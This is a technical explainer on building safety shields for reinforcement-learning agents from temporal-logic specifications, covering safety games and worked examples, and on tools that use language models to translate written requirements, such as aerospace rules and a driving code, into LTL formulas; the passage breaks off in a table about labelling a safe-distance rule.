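# Building safety shields automatically from written requirements, demonstrations and accident reports

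## What a shield is and which parts people still write by hand

Shielding is a method for keeping an autonomous agent, such as a robot, a vehicle controller or a game-playing program, within formal safety rules while it operates. The agent usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on behaviour that earns more. This process does not rule out dangerous actions, either during training, when the agent has to experiment, or afterwards. A shield is a separate component between the agent and its surroundings. It checks each action the agent proposes against a specification, a formal statement of the allowed behaviours, and then passes the action, blocks it, or replaces it with a safe one. It intervenes when the action would violate the specification immediately or lead to a situation where a later violation is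 unavoidable.

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) dealt with circuits too complex to prove correct. It proposed leaving the circuit unchanged and attaching a small shield to its outputs, which would enforce a few critical properties and change an output only when necessary. The running example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. It has three rules: the two roads never both have green, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never switches from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A real controller may also contain timers, car sensors and traffic optimisation, but the shield can be built without modelling any of these. When Bloem and colleagues planted a bug that made the lights skip the all-red moment in one rare situation, the shield changed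 the output to red on both roads for that single step and then let the controller continue.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to learning agents and described two places to put the shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A shield placed after the agent replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. The first arrangement needs a learning algorithm that can restrict its choices to the list. The second works with almost any agent, including one that has finished learning, but it can interfere with training because the action that earned the reward may not be the one the agent chose.

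### From a formula to a table of allowed actions

Construction starts from a specification, commonly a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of events. Its building blocks are atomic propositions, basic true-or-false statements about one moment, such as "the valve is open". A trace is the recorded sequence of such moments from one run. Besides the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" (written →), LTL has four main operators. At a given position in the trace:

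- X p is true if p holds at the next position.
- F p is true if p holds now or at some later position.
- G p is true if p holds now and at every later position.
- p U q is true if q holds now or later, and p holds at every position before that.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their worked example. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to protect the valve, each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. With one step per second, half of the valve rule is G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)), which means that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

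Shields enforce safety specifications, which are requirements whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps and can't be undone by later events. "The tank never overflows" is a safety specification, but "the tank is eventually full" isn't, because a tank that isn't full yet could always fill later. Adding a deadline turns the second requirement into a safety specification, and Bloem and colleagues set a limit on the number of steps whenever a property contained "eventually".

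The next step turns the formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one moment at a time and enters a rejecting state once a violation has occurred. "Never overflow" needs only two states, one for "fine so far" and one for "violated". The valve rule needs more, because the states must also record how long ago the valve last changed.

An automaton can recognise an overflow, but information about how fast water flows has to come from an environment model, a simplified description of how the world can respond to each action. In the tank's model, an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The model can leave out a great deal, including how much energy the heater uses at each water level, which is what the agent is there to learn. But Alshiekh and colleagues require the model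 to be conservative: it must allow everything that can really happen, though it may also allow things that never happen.

Software then combines the automaton and the model into a product, which runs them side by side. Each state of the product pairs one automaton state with one model state, so it records both the current situation and the history relevant to the rule. For the water tank, the product has 602 states.

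On the product, the software solves a safety game. One player is the agent, which chooses actions. The other is the environment, which chooses among the responses that the model permits, and which the calculation treats as an opponent trying to bring about a violation. The states from which the agent can avoid violation for ever, whatever the environment does, form the safe region, also called the winning region. A short repeated calculation finds it:

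- W₀ is the set of all product states that have not failed.
- Wᵢ₊₁ contains each state of Wᵢ that has at least one action for which every environment response leads to a state in Wᵢ.

The software starts with all the states that are not failures and removes any state with no action that is sure to keep the agent inside the set. Each removal may leave other states without such an action, so the software repeats the pass until there is nothing left to remove. This must happen eventually because there are finitely many states. The remaining set, called the fixed point, is the safe region. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the same calculation starting from the failed states and adding every state from which the environment can force the agent into the growing set. Both versions take time proportional to the size of the game graph.

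Finally, for each state in the safe region, the software makes a table of the actions that keep the agent inside the region under every response. This table is the shield, and at run time it only has to be looked up. In the water-tank shield, one entry forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres could enter and none might leave, so a tank holding 94 litres could reach its limit of 100.

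### A cart and a closed barrier

In a smaller example, a cart is d cells before a barrier crossing and moves at speed v, which is 0, 1 or 2. At each step it picks a new speed within 1 of the old one and moves that many cells. The barrier stays closed, so the cart fails if it reaches d ≤ 0. The specification is G ¬crossing, where ¬ means "not" and the atomic proposition "crossing" is true when d ≤ 0. Its automaton has two states, "fine so far" and "violated", so a product state is in effect the pair (d, v).

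W₀ contains every pair with d of 1 or more. The first pass removes pairs from which the cart cannot stay in that set. At (1, 2) the cart can choose speed 1 and land on d = 0, or speed 2 and land on d = −1. It cannot choose speed 0, because it can drop only one speed per step. The cart has not failed at (1, 2) but cannot avoid failing, so the pass removes that pair and keeps all the others. At (1, 1) the cart can stop, and at (2, 2) it can slow to 1, reach (1, 1) and stop on the next step.

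The second pass asks whether losing (1, 2) has trapped anything else. Two pairs lead there, (3, 1) and (3, 2), in both cases by choosing speed 2. Both have an alternative, since speed 1 takes the cart to (2, 1), so both stay in the set. The pass removes nothing and the calculation ends. The safe region is every pair with d ≥ 1 except (1, 2), and the table of allowed new speeds is this:

| Cells to the crossing | Current speed 0 | Current speed 1 | Current speed 2 |
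|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | 0 | 0 | outside the safe region |
| d = 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| d = 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| d = 4 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The row for d = 3 shows how a shield differs from a simple check on the next move. Speed 2 from (3, 1) or (3, 2) causes no failure on that step, because the cart ends up one cell short of the crossing. A one-step check would allow it, but every option then left to the cart is a violation, so the shield must already forbid speed 2 at d = 3.

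With dry rails and a closed barrier, the environment has only one response to each action. Suppose instead that the rails may be wet, and that a moving cart sometimes slides one cell further than its speed. The pair (2, 2) then drops out of the safe region too, because even if the cart slows to 1, a slide takes it two cells and onto the crossing. The ban on speed 2 now starts five cells before the crossing instead of three.

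### What the software does and what people do

Once the formula and the model exist, software can do the rest. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) says that software typically generates the automaton from a temporal-logic formula. Standard tools such as the open-source library Spot do this conversion. In some projects, people skip the formula and draw the automaton by hand. The prototype by Bloem and colleagues read its properties as automata in a simple text format, so for the traffic lights a person had already turned three English sentences into an automaton with three ordinary states and an error state.

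Building a shield automatically can still be slow. The traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second. But for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which device may use a shared data line, the tool had not finished after an hour on one combination of three rules, which came to 17 automaton states and nine signals. Much of that time was due to the extra requirement to disturb the original circuit as little as possible. The shields that Alshiekh and colleagues built for their grid worlds, a simulated car and the water tank each took about two seconds or less.

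People still choose the rules, write the formulas and define the atomic propositions. They also provide a labelling function, which decides from observations which propositions are true, and usually the environment model. Papers tend to cover all this in a sentence, so it is easy to overlook. Alshiekh and colleagues take both the model and the function that maps the world's state to labels as given. For the simulated car, the shield's input was which side of the car lay within 60 pixels of a wall, and somebody had to choose both that measure and the cut-off. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not to surface without divers on board while it still had enough. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield's inputs (depth, oxygen and number of divers) were computed from the simulator's internal state, which a real submarine would not have,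 so there was no need to recognise them in an image.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) is the most recent attempt to shorten this list. It presents a toolkit with two parts. TempestPy is a Python library that computes shields and connects them to ordinary reinforcement-learning code. MiniGridSafe extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with hazards such as slippery tiles and adversaries that chase the agent.

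The shields here are probabilistic. Instead of asking whether failure is possible at all, the software computes a risk for each action a in each state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and m(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from s′ onwards. An action is allowed if its risk does not exceed the user's threshold. If no action qualifies, the shield placed before the agent allows the least risky ones. If another actor may be hostile, the calculation assumes its worst behaviour, as in the safety game.

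With TempestPy alone, the user has to write the environment model in PRISM, a specialised language for probabilistic systems. The user also writes a translation function that turns each observation into a state of that model, which does the work of the labelling function. MiniGridSafe takes over both jobs. One command produces the PRISM model from the definition of the grid world, and because the two match by construction, no translation function is necessary. The division of labour then looks like this:

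| Part | Usual practice | MiniGridSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of rules | person | person |
| Formula | person | person, as a one-line query |
| Atomic propositions | person | labels in the generated model |
| Labelling or translation function | person | not needed |
| Environment model | person | software |
| Risk threshold, for probabilistic shields | person | person |
| Automaton | software, sometimes drawn by hand | not needed for "never reach" rules |
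| Game or risk calculation, table of allowed actions | software | software |

Pranger and Könighofer tried it on two small worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents earned high reward early and had only a few accidents, while the unshielded agent eventually performed reasonably but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and stayed away from the adversary, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it.

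This saves work, but it depends on the grid world already being a program. Every wall, tile and slip probability is written in code, so producing a PRISM model means translating one formal description into another. A railway has no source code to translate, and Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a formidable challenge in general. The further translations they plan are for other simulation libraries. Their tool also lists every state individually, which for now limits it to small state spaces. Even in MiniGridSafe, a person still decides that the agent should avoid lava and how much risk of touching it is acceptable.

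### What the guarantee depends on

A shield built from a safety game guarantees that no action the agent proposes can lead to a violation, provided that the agent starts in the safe region and the specification, labelling function and environment model are all correct. This holds for untrained and skilled agents alike, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The cart example shows what a mistake in the specification, labelling function or model would do.

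A specification is correct if it forbids what its author meant to forbid. Suppose the author of the cart's rule writes a formula that forbids only standing still on the crossing. The software will produce a shield that enforces this formula but still lets the cart drive through the closed barrier.

The labelling function has to be right at every step. If a position sensor reads one cell too high, a cart at (3, 2) appears to be at (4, 2), where speed 2 is allowed. One step later the cart is actually at (1, 2), where no action can keep it safe. Könighofer and colleagues also note that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

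The environment model has to include every way the environment can respond to an action. If the table for dry rails is used on wet ones, the cart can end up on the crossing even though the shield approved every action. At (4, 2) the shield allows speed 2, and without a slide the cart reaches (2, 2). The only speed allowed there is 1, but the cart then slides onto the crossing. Alshiekh and colleagues built this limit into the game. Once an observation arrives that is impossible under the model, the game counts as won by the agent, because the shield is only required to work in environments that fit the model. In the field, such an observation is evidence that the model was wrong, and the shield no longer guarantees safety. Waga and colleagues try to rely less on a hand-made model by learning an approximate one while the agent trains, which reduces violations but does not rule them out.

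Probabilistic shields guarantee less, even when all the inputs are correct, because the usual kind limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an agent that must keep its chance of failure within four steps to at most 0.1. At each step it can choose a risky action, which has a failure probability of 0.1, or a harmless one. The usual shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always behave safely from then on. An agent that takes the risky action four times in a row fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent.

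Making the model more pessimistic restricts the cart further and can eventually leave it with no safe states. Allowing for wet rails already slows the cart from five cells out. If the model also allows for a gust of wind pushing a stopped cart forward one cell at any step, the calculation removes every state with d = 1, then every state with d = 2, and so on along the track until none are left. The specification is then unrealizable, meaning that no strategy can satisfy it against everything the model permits. Software can detect this before anyone deploys a shield. In such cases, Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement if possible.

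## Translating written requirements into temporal logic

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. For shields, it would replace writing the LTL formula by hand. The program must find the basic statements in a sentence and join them with the right operators in the right order. For example, given "the cart must stay off the crossing while the barrier is closed", it should extract "closed" and "crossing" and produce G(closed → ¬crossing). Current language models are very good at finding the statements but much less reliable at joining them.

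### Patterns, restricted English and the first language-model tools

In the late 1990s Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue of the kinds of temporal requirement that recur in practice, with their formulas. For instance, "Every request eventually gets a response" has the formula G(request → F response). An engineer who recognised the pattern only had to fill in the names in its formula.

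With NASA's FRET tool, engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETish instead of writing formulas. The tool translates the requirements into metric temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time limits, and other programs can then check whether they are realizable. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) point out in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* that engineers have to learn such a template language and its limits before they can use it, while most industrial documents are in ordinary prose.

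Two tools from 2023 used language models to translate ordinary prose into temporal logic. The first, nl2spec by Matthias Cosler and colleagues, prompts a large language model to produce a formula and a list matching fragments of the sentence to fragments of the formula. If an entry is wrong, the user corrects it and the model translates the sentence again. On 36 hard sentences, nl2spec with OpenAI's Codex model got 44.4 per cent right unaided and 86.1 per cent with a user's help, according to figures reproduced in *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026).

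The second tool, NL2TL by Yongchao Chen and colleagues, first uses a large model to replace the domain phrases in a sentence with placeholders such as prop_1. A smaller model, trained further on pairs of sentences and formulas, then translates the resulting sentence into a formula.

### Placeholders and a grammar

Replacing nouns and verbs with placeholders makes sentences about traffic lights and robots look much alike, so a model needs fewer training examples from each field. But a general-purpose model that rewrites a sentence also tends to tidy it up. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which the model dropped the word "eventually", the only clue to the timing.

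The GraFT system uses BERT, a small model that labels the words of a sentence without rewriting them. It gives each word the number of the atomic proposition the word belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", both "asset" and "it" are labelled 2 and become prop_2. On texts with 11 to 15 propositions, BERT did this step correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for GPT-4.

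A second small model, T5, writes the formula one token (a word, part of a word or symbol) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. GraFT keeps track of the current position in the grammar of temporal logic and sets the score of every token that cannot come next to −∞. The probability of an allowed token v is then

p′(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over the tokens u that the grammar allows next

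and every other token has probability zero. After "G (", for example, a proposition or "¬" can follow but "→" cannot. This leaves between 1 and 20 candidates out of 32,182. English and colleagues apply the same restriction during training. Because the sum has fewer terms, the probability of the correct token can only rise or stay the same, and the model wastes no training on symbols that could never be right.

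The output is always a grammatical formula, but it can still misstate the requirement. For example, G(a → F b) and G(a → X b) are both grammatical, but the first allows any delay before b, while the second requires b at the next step.

English and colleagues tested GraFT on 1,000 sentences from each of three collections of robot commands. After training on 2,000 examples, its accuracy was between 99.1 and 99.9 per cent. The collections contain thousands of different sentences but only 39, 142 and 188 different formulas. When GraFT was trained on two collections and tested on the third, its accuracy was 63.2, 41.1 or 21.2 per cent, depending on which was left out. NL2TL did worse in all three cases. Much of GraFT's near-perfect accuracy therefore comes from training on the same small set of formulas.

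### Building the formula as a tree

Requirements for real machines often put conditions inside other conditions. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. The model identified 98.5 per cent of the atomic propositions but translated only 49 of the requirements correctly. One requirement specified how to combine the angles from two navigation modules "unless" the system switched to a single module or the GPS signal returned. In the experts' formula, the combined angle applies until one of those events happens. GPT-4o left out the "until" and instead added the absence of those events to the conditions for the rule to apply.

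Their tool, Req2LTL, uses the language model only to take the sentence apart:

1. Find the outermost scope, such as "always" or an operating mode. If the sentence names none, use G.
2. If the remaining clause has a temporal operator over the whole of it, such as "eventually", make that a branch of the tree and continue below it.
3. If the clause contains a connective such as "and", "if" or "until", split it there and treat each half in the same way.
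4. When a clause cannot be split further, write it as an atomic proposition with a variable, a comparison and a value.

Take the rule "in descent mode, if the altitude is below 50 metres, the gear stays locked until touchdown". G goes at the top of the tree and the mode becomes a condition beneath it. The altitude is a second condition inside the first, and "until" joins the last two statements. An ordinary program checks that every operator has the right number of branches and then converts the tree from the bottom up by fixed rules:

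G(descent → (altitude < 50 → (locked U touchdown)))

Each valid tree gives exactly one formula, so converting it introduces no errors. An engineer can also view the tree as a diagram and correct it.

Two experts judged whether each output was equivalent to the reference formula. On the 112 requirements, Req2LTL scored 88.4 per cent with GPT-4o and 86.6 per cent with DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o, an adapted version of NL2TL scored 65.2 per cent and nl2spec scored 56.3 per cent. Most of the gain seems to come from working in small steps. When the researchers kept the tree but asked for all of it in a single prompt, accuracy fell to 58.9 per cent, lower than the 65.2 per cent they got by asking directly for the formula without the tree.

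The 13 remaining errors came from vague or incomplete requirements. One specified a heading adjustment "as soon as possible". The model translated this with F, but the experts wanted X. Engineers using the diagram corrected all 13 errors within ten minutes.

The test set left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because the researchers thought LTL could not express them. Shields often need such limits. If each step lasts a fixed time, as in the water tank, LTL can express a limit by counting steps with X, but the 88.4 per cent does not measure how well Req2LTL would translate such requirements.

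### One requirement from document to formula

A later tool from the same group, AeroReq2LTL, uses restricted English again, but a language model writes it. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) follows one requirement through the whole process. The requirement comes from software that turns a satellite towards the Sun when its orientation is unknown or abnormal. Under this requirement, the navigation computer must immediately switch to the star tracker if the satellite is in inertial navigation mode and has had no signal from BeiDou, China's satellite positioning system, for more than 12.8 seconds.

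To collect the context, the program extracts the paragraph and the nearby table that describes the software's variables from the PDF. The table shows that flagBD records whether the BeiDou signal is available, deTCount is the timer, and flagSTS gives the status of the star tracker.

**Replacing the phrases.** A dictionary of aerospace terms, updated from this table, turns each phrase into a condition on a variable:

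| Phrase in the requirement | Atomic proposition |
|---|---|
| in inertial navigation mode | subMode = INM |
| no BeiDou signal | flagBD = FALSE |
| for more than 12.8 seconds | deTCount > 12.8 |
| switch to the star tracker | flagSTS = TRUE |

The language model picks a sentence template and fills its slots. Here it picks the template for responses to a state and sets the mode to subMode = INM, the component to the navigation computer, and the timing to "immediately". The condition is flagBD = FALSE and deTCount > 12.8, and the response is flagSTS = TRUE.

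**Converting the template.** Fixed rules put the mode and the condition to the left of the arrow and the response to the right. "Immediately" means within the same step, so it adds no temporal operator. The result is

G((subMode = INM ∧ flagBD = FALSE ∧ deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE)

For comparison, nl2spec produced a formula of the form G((a ∧ b) → F c). This omits the 12.8 seconds, and its F allows the switch at any later time, so the formula is not a safety specification and a shield could not enforce it.

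The choice of template also affects the timing. The template for a change of operating mode requires the new mode at the next step, which adds an X operator to the formula. The model chose the right template for 71 of the document's 79 requirements. In several of its mistakes, it treated other changes of state as changes of operating mode.

Experts judged that 76 of the 79 requirements could be translated into LTL. With GPT-4o, AeroReq2LTL translated 67 of these correctly, or 88 per cent. It also produced formulas for the three requirements that should have had none, so 85 per cent of its 79 outputs were correct. Using X ("next") in place of F ("eventually") counted as an error. Plain prompting of GPT-4o gave 27 correct formulas, and nl2spec gave 46. AeroReq2LTL gave 53 without its dictionary and 41 without its templates.

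People still did part of the work. The researchers built the dictionary from eight earlier projects, and aerospace engineers checked its entries, including variables with names as similar as flagSP and flagSPS. The result only weakly confirms the earlier spacecraft test, because the same group ran both tests and both included sun-search software.

### Small models and a check for contradictions

Companies may not want to send confidential requirements to an outside provider. The LTLGuard tool from Andresel and colleagues therefore uses models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a company's own computers. For each requirement, it finds similar sentences in a library of translated examples and adds them to the prompt. It restricts the output to valid grammar and sends the model an error message if the formula still cannot be parsed. The BLACK solver then checks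 whether any trace could satisfy all the formulas together. If none can, it returns a small set of formulas that contradict one another.

This check can reveal errors in the translation as well as in the requirements document. In one test, the requirements were that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. The solver correctly reported a contradiction, but the model had mistranslated the second requirement as G ¬request, which means that no request is ever made. The reported conflict was between this formula and the third requirement, which revealed the mistake. Without the third requirement, the solver would have found no contradiction, because the other two formulas are both satisfied if no request is ever made.

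On 70 test sentences, LTLGuard raised the score of Qwen2.5-14B from 68.5 to 78.6 per cent and that of the much weaker Mistral-7B from 7.1 to 40.0 per cent. Any formula logically equivalent to the expected one counted as correct. Most of the improvement came from the retrieved examples. With the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, describing the grammar in the prompt and enforcing it raised the share of valid formulas from 51.4 to 85.7 per cent, but the share of correct ones fell from 31.4 to 27.1 per cent. Adding the retrieved examples raised the share of correct formulas to 67.1 per cent.

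LTLGuard also scored 75 per cent on nl2spec's 36 hard sentences, but 15 of them had the same structure as examples in its library. Without those examples it scored 50 per cent, or 63.9 per cent if the judges accepted other plausible readings. One sentence begins "Whenever a and b do not hold", which can mean that neither holds or that they don't both hold. The model followed whichever reading the retrieved example used. A company could use the library to fix the intended readings in advance, though a mistake in one example would then spread to every similar sentence.

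### Comparing formulas by what they allow

Another way to find mistakes is to produce several formulas for the same text and see where they disagree. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) does this with automata. It uses LTL over finite traces, which has the same operators as standard LTL but assumes each run ends.

The instruction "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there", where AP1 and AP2 are places, could be translated into at least two formulas. One requires only a visit to AP1 followed at some point by a permanent stay at AP2. The other also forbids any visit to AP2 before AP1. If a robot goes to AP2, then to AP1, then back to AP2 and stays there, it satisfies the first formula but violates the second. Software can find such a run, and a language model can judge whether one run fits the instruction more easily than it can write the whole formula.

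NeuroSTAR turns each candidate formula i into an automaton. If Dᵢ is the set of runs that candidate i accepts, the program computes two differences:

- Uᵢ = Dᵢ \ (the union of all other Dⱼ), the runs that only candidate i accepts.
- Vᵢ = (the union of all other Dⱼ) \ Dᵢ, the runs that candidate i rejects but at least one other accepts.

The method takes a few sample runs from each set and asks a language model which of them the text allows. The models that wrote the formulas receive the answers and try again. The process stops when at least three candidates need few corrections and the most central of them is close to another, or when all the candidates are equivalent. If every model makes the same mistake at the start, there are no differences to compare and the method misses the mistake. Saha and colleagues accept this because they found that the models were all wrong together much less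 often than they were all right together.

The candidates came from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, each run at a low and a high randomness setting. Kimi also acted as the judge. Before testing, Saha and colleagues checked four existing collections of short sentences and found wrong reference formulas, ambiguous sentences and, in one collection, 76 of 100 test items that also appeared in the training data. On the cleaned collections, NeuroSTAR scored between 75.8 and 94.1 per cent, counting only formulas logically equivalent to the reference. It scored 96.4 and 100 per cent on versions of two collections that left out sentences with uncertain timing. On the same versions, single prompts with five examples to the same models averaged 93.4 and 97.4 per cent, so recent models can translate short, clear sentences well without NeuroSTAR's extra steps.

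Saha and colleagues then tested NeuroSTAR on 108 sections of the Virginia driving code, which averaged 273 words, compared with nine words per entry in a collection of robot instructions. No reference formulas existed for these sections, so the researchers used a weaker test. They took one of the shortest runs that violated each formula and asked people whether it also broke the law. Raters were told to answer yes only if they were sure, and a third rater decided when the first two disagreed. NeuroSTAR produced a final formula for 107 sections, but one formula was true of every run and so forbade nothing. Of the other 106, 89 (about 84 per cent) passed the test.

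A formula can pass and still be wrong, because the test looks at only one forbidden run and at none of the permitted ones. The section on emergency vehicles shows how this could happen. A driver must pull over when an ambulance approaches with lights and siren, as quickly as conditions permit, and wait until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. The formula was

G((φ₁ ∧ ¬officer) → F(φ₂ ∧ ((φ₂ U φ₃) ∨ G φ₂)))

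Here φ₁ means that the emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, φ₂ that the driver's car has stopped at the side away from any junction, and φ₃ that φ₁ is no longer true or an officer is directing traffic. Saha and colleagues present this formula as a good translation. It captures the officer, the place to stop and the wait, but the F operator allows any delay before stopping. A driver who ignores the ambulance and parks at the roadside an hour later satisfies the formula, because by then φ₂ and φ₃ are true. A test based on a forbidden run cannot detect this.

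### Answering questions instead of writing text

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes translators that use a classifier instead of a text-writing model. The classifier reads an instruction and chooses from a fixed set of answers. For "visit street 5 but never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether there is a place to visit, which one, whether there is a place to avoid, and which one. A simple program assembles the answers into F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. The classifier is a modified version of LAYA, an open model with 421 million parameters, and it answers all the questions in a single pass.

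An expert has to write the list of questions or take it from a pattern catalogue, and the translator can only produce formulas that the list covers. For nested rules, Schön and colleagues build the formula from the top down. At each level the classifier chooses which operator or proposition goes in each open position. Suppose that a robot at street 5 must from then on keep out of parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. This rule takes five passes:

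1. G
2. →
3. street_5 on the left, U on the right
4. ¬ and house_4 under the U
5. parking_lot_2 under the ¬

The result is G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). Limiting the depth guarantees that the process ends, but a wrong choice near the top affects everything below it.

Schön and colleagues compared their translators with 25 language models that run locally, using three sets of instructions and hardware as small as a Raspberry Pi 5. They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. They report that their translators were at least as accurate as the best local models and used up to ten times less running time and energy. On a new set of instructions for a mining rover, their translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model trained on the same data. Such a translator could suit a robot that receives new orders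 in the field without a network connection. Speed matters less than accuracy when translating rules for a shield, because those rules rarely change during operation.

### Why scores fall on real documents

The figures below come from different tests, so only some of them can be compared directly.

| Study | Text | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | robot commands, familiar collections | agreement with the reference | 99.1–99.9% |
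| English and colleagues | robot commands, unfamiliar collection | agreement with the reference | 21.2–63.2% |
| Ma and colleagues, Req2LTL | short sentences, three collections | identical text | 94.5–96.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, Req2LTL | 112 spacecraft requirements | equivalence, judged by two experts | 88.4% |
| Ma and colleagues, AeroReq2LTL | 76 satellite requirements | same meaning as the experts' formula | 88% |
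| Andresel and colleagues | 36 hard sentences, no matching examples | agreement with one expert reading | 50% |
| Saha and colleagues | short sentences, four collections | logical equivalence | 75.8–94.1% |
| Saha and colleagues | 106 sections of the driving code | one forbidden run really breaks the law | 84% |

The Req2LTL study gives the clearest comparison because it ran the same tools with GPT-4o on both short sentences and spacecraft requirements. Between the short sentences and the spacecraft requirements, accuracy fell from about 96 to 65 per cent for NL2TL and from about 91 to 56 per cent for nl2spec, but by only about seven points for Req2LTL. The scoring cannot explain these drops, because it was stricter on the short sentences, where a formula had to match the reference character for character. On the spacecraft requirements, experts judged whether the formulas were equivalent.

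The spacecraft requirements averaged 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 for the short sentences. About 63 per cent of the spacecraft requirements had at least two layers of nesting, compared with about 10 per cent of the short sentences. The short sentences also came with placeholders, so the tools did not have to work out which technical phrases formed one proposition. Engineers also leave out timing that their colleagues would take for granted.

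The main problem in translating the driving code was missing vocabulary. The formulas could use only the 352 atomic propositions that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had listed for the whole code. The section on aggressive driving covers speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings, among other things, but its formula was just G ¬ego_aggressive_driving, where "ego" is the driver's own car. The formula leaves out what the law counts as aggressive driving, so whoever decides when that proposition is true has to supply it. The formulas also omitted many speeds and distances because the list had no propositions for them.

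All the spacecraft and satellite scores come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are now old. Newer models would probably handle nesting better, but they would still have to guess what "as soon as possible" means if the document doesn't define it.

### Different formulas from the same model

Language models choose their output partly at random, so a model can translate the same requirement into a different formula on a second attempt. To measure this, Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements, ranging from easy to very hard, from seven real software documents. They gave each requirement five times to each of six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. People judged the resulting 450 formulas by their meaning.

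The measure of consistency is the share of pairs of attempts that agree. If n attempts fall into groups of identical answers with sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, then

C = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Five identical answers give a value of 1. Four identical answers and one different answer give 0.6, because six of the ten pairs agree. Newcomb and Ochoa describe this as a measure of syntactic reproducibility, so a low value may partly reflect different ways of writing the same rule. A high value does not show that the answer is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake five times.

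Newcomb and Ochoa also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. This measure can make an unreliable model look good. If two of five attempts are right, pass@1 is 0.4 but pass@3 is 0.9, and someone still has to recognise a correct formula among the three. They conclude that current models are good enough to assist in semi-automated work.

Translations also differ more often when the text is harder. Saha and colleagues compared the first formulas from their two models, each run at two settings. All four formulas behaved identically for 86.7 per cent of the short robot instructions but for only 25 per cent of the driving-code sections.

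Changing the nouns in a requirement can be enough to change its translation. Andresel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B, without their tool, to translate six sentences such as "Every request is eventually granted" and "Every order is eventually shipped". It translated three correctly, as G(p → F q). It translated the other three as G F q, which for the orders means that shipping must keep happening for ever, whether or not anyone has placed an order.

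## Connecting the words of a rule to what the system observes

To enforce the formula G ¬too_close, which translates "never get too close to a person", a shield needs a labelling function that works out whether "too_close" is true from a camera image, a laser scan or a variable in the robot's software. If this function returns "false" at every step, the automaton never leaves its first state and the shield approves every action, even if the formula translates the rule perfectly.

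Sometimes the labelling function is trivial, as with the satellite's ready-made flagBD variable. Agents that use software tools are harder to observe, because a rule about "customer data" has to apply to free text in emails and search results. The MENTOR system uses a language model to label the outputs of such tools. Robots get their labels from sensors, which are sometimes wrong.

### What "a safe distance from people" leaves open

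Suppose a factory wants its robot arm to "keep a safe distance from people". Before a shield can enforce this, somebody has to make at least these choices:

| Choice | Possible answers | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a person | a whole figure, or any visible part of one | a worker reaching round a machine, with only an arm in view |
| Where the distance starts | the robot's base, or its nearest moving part | an arm stretched out by a metre |
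| Where the distance ends | the person's feet, or the nearest part of the body | someone leaning forward |
| How far is safe | a fixed distance, or one that grows with speed | a fast-moving arm |
| What to do when the sensor is unsure | assume nobody is there, or assume somebody is | a dim corner of the workshop |

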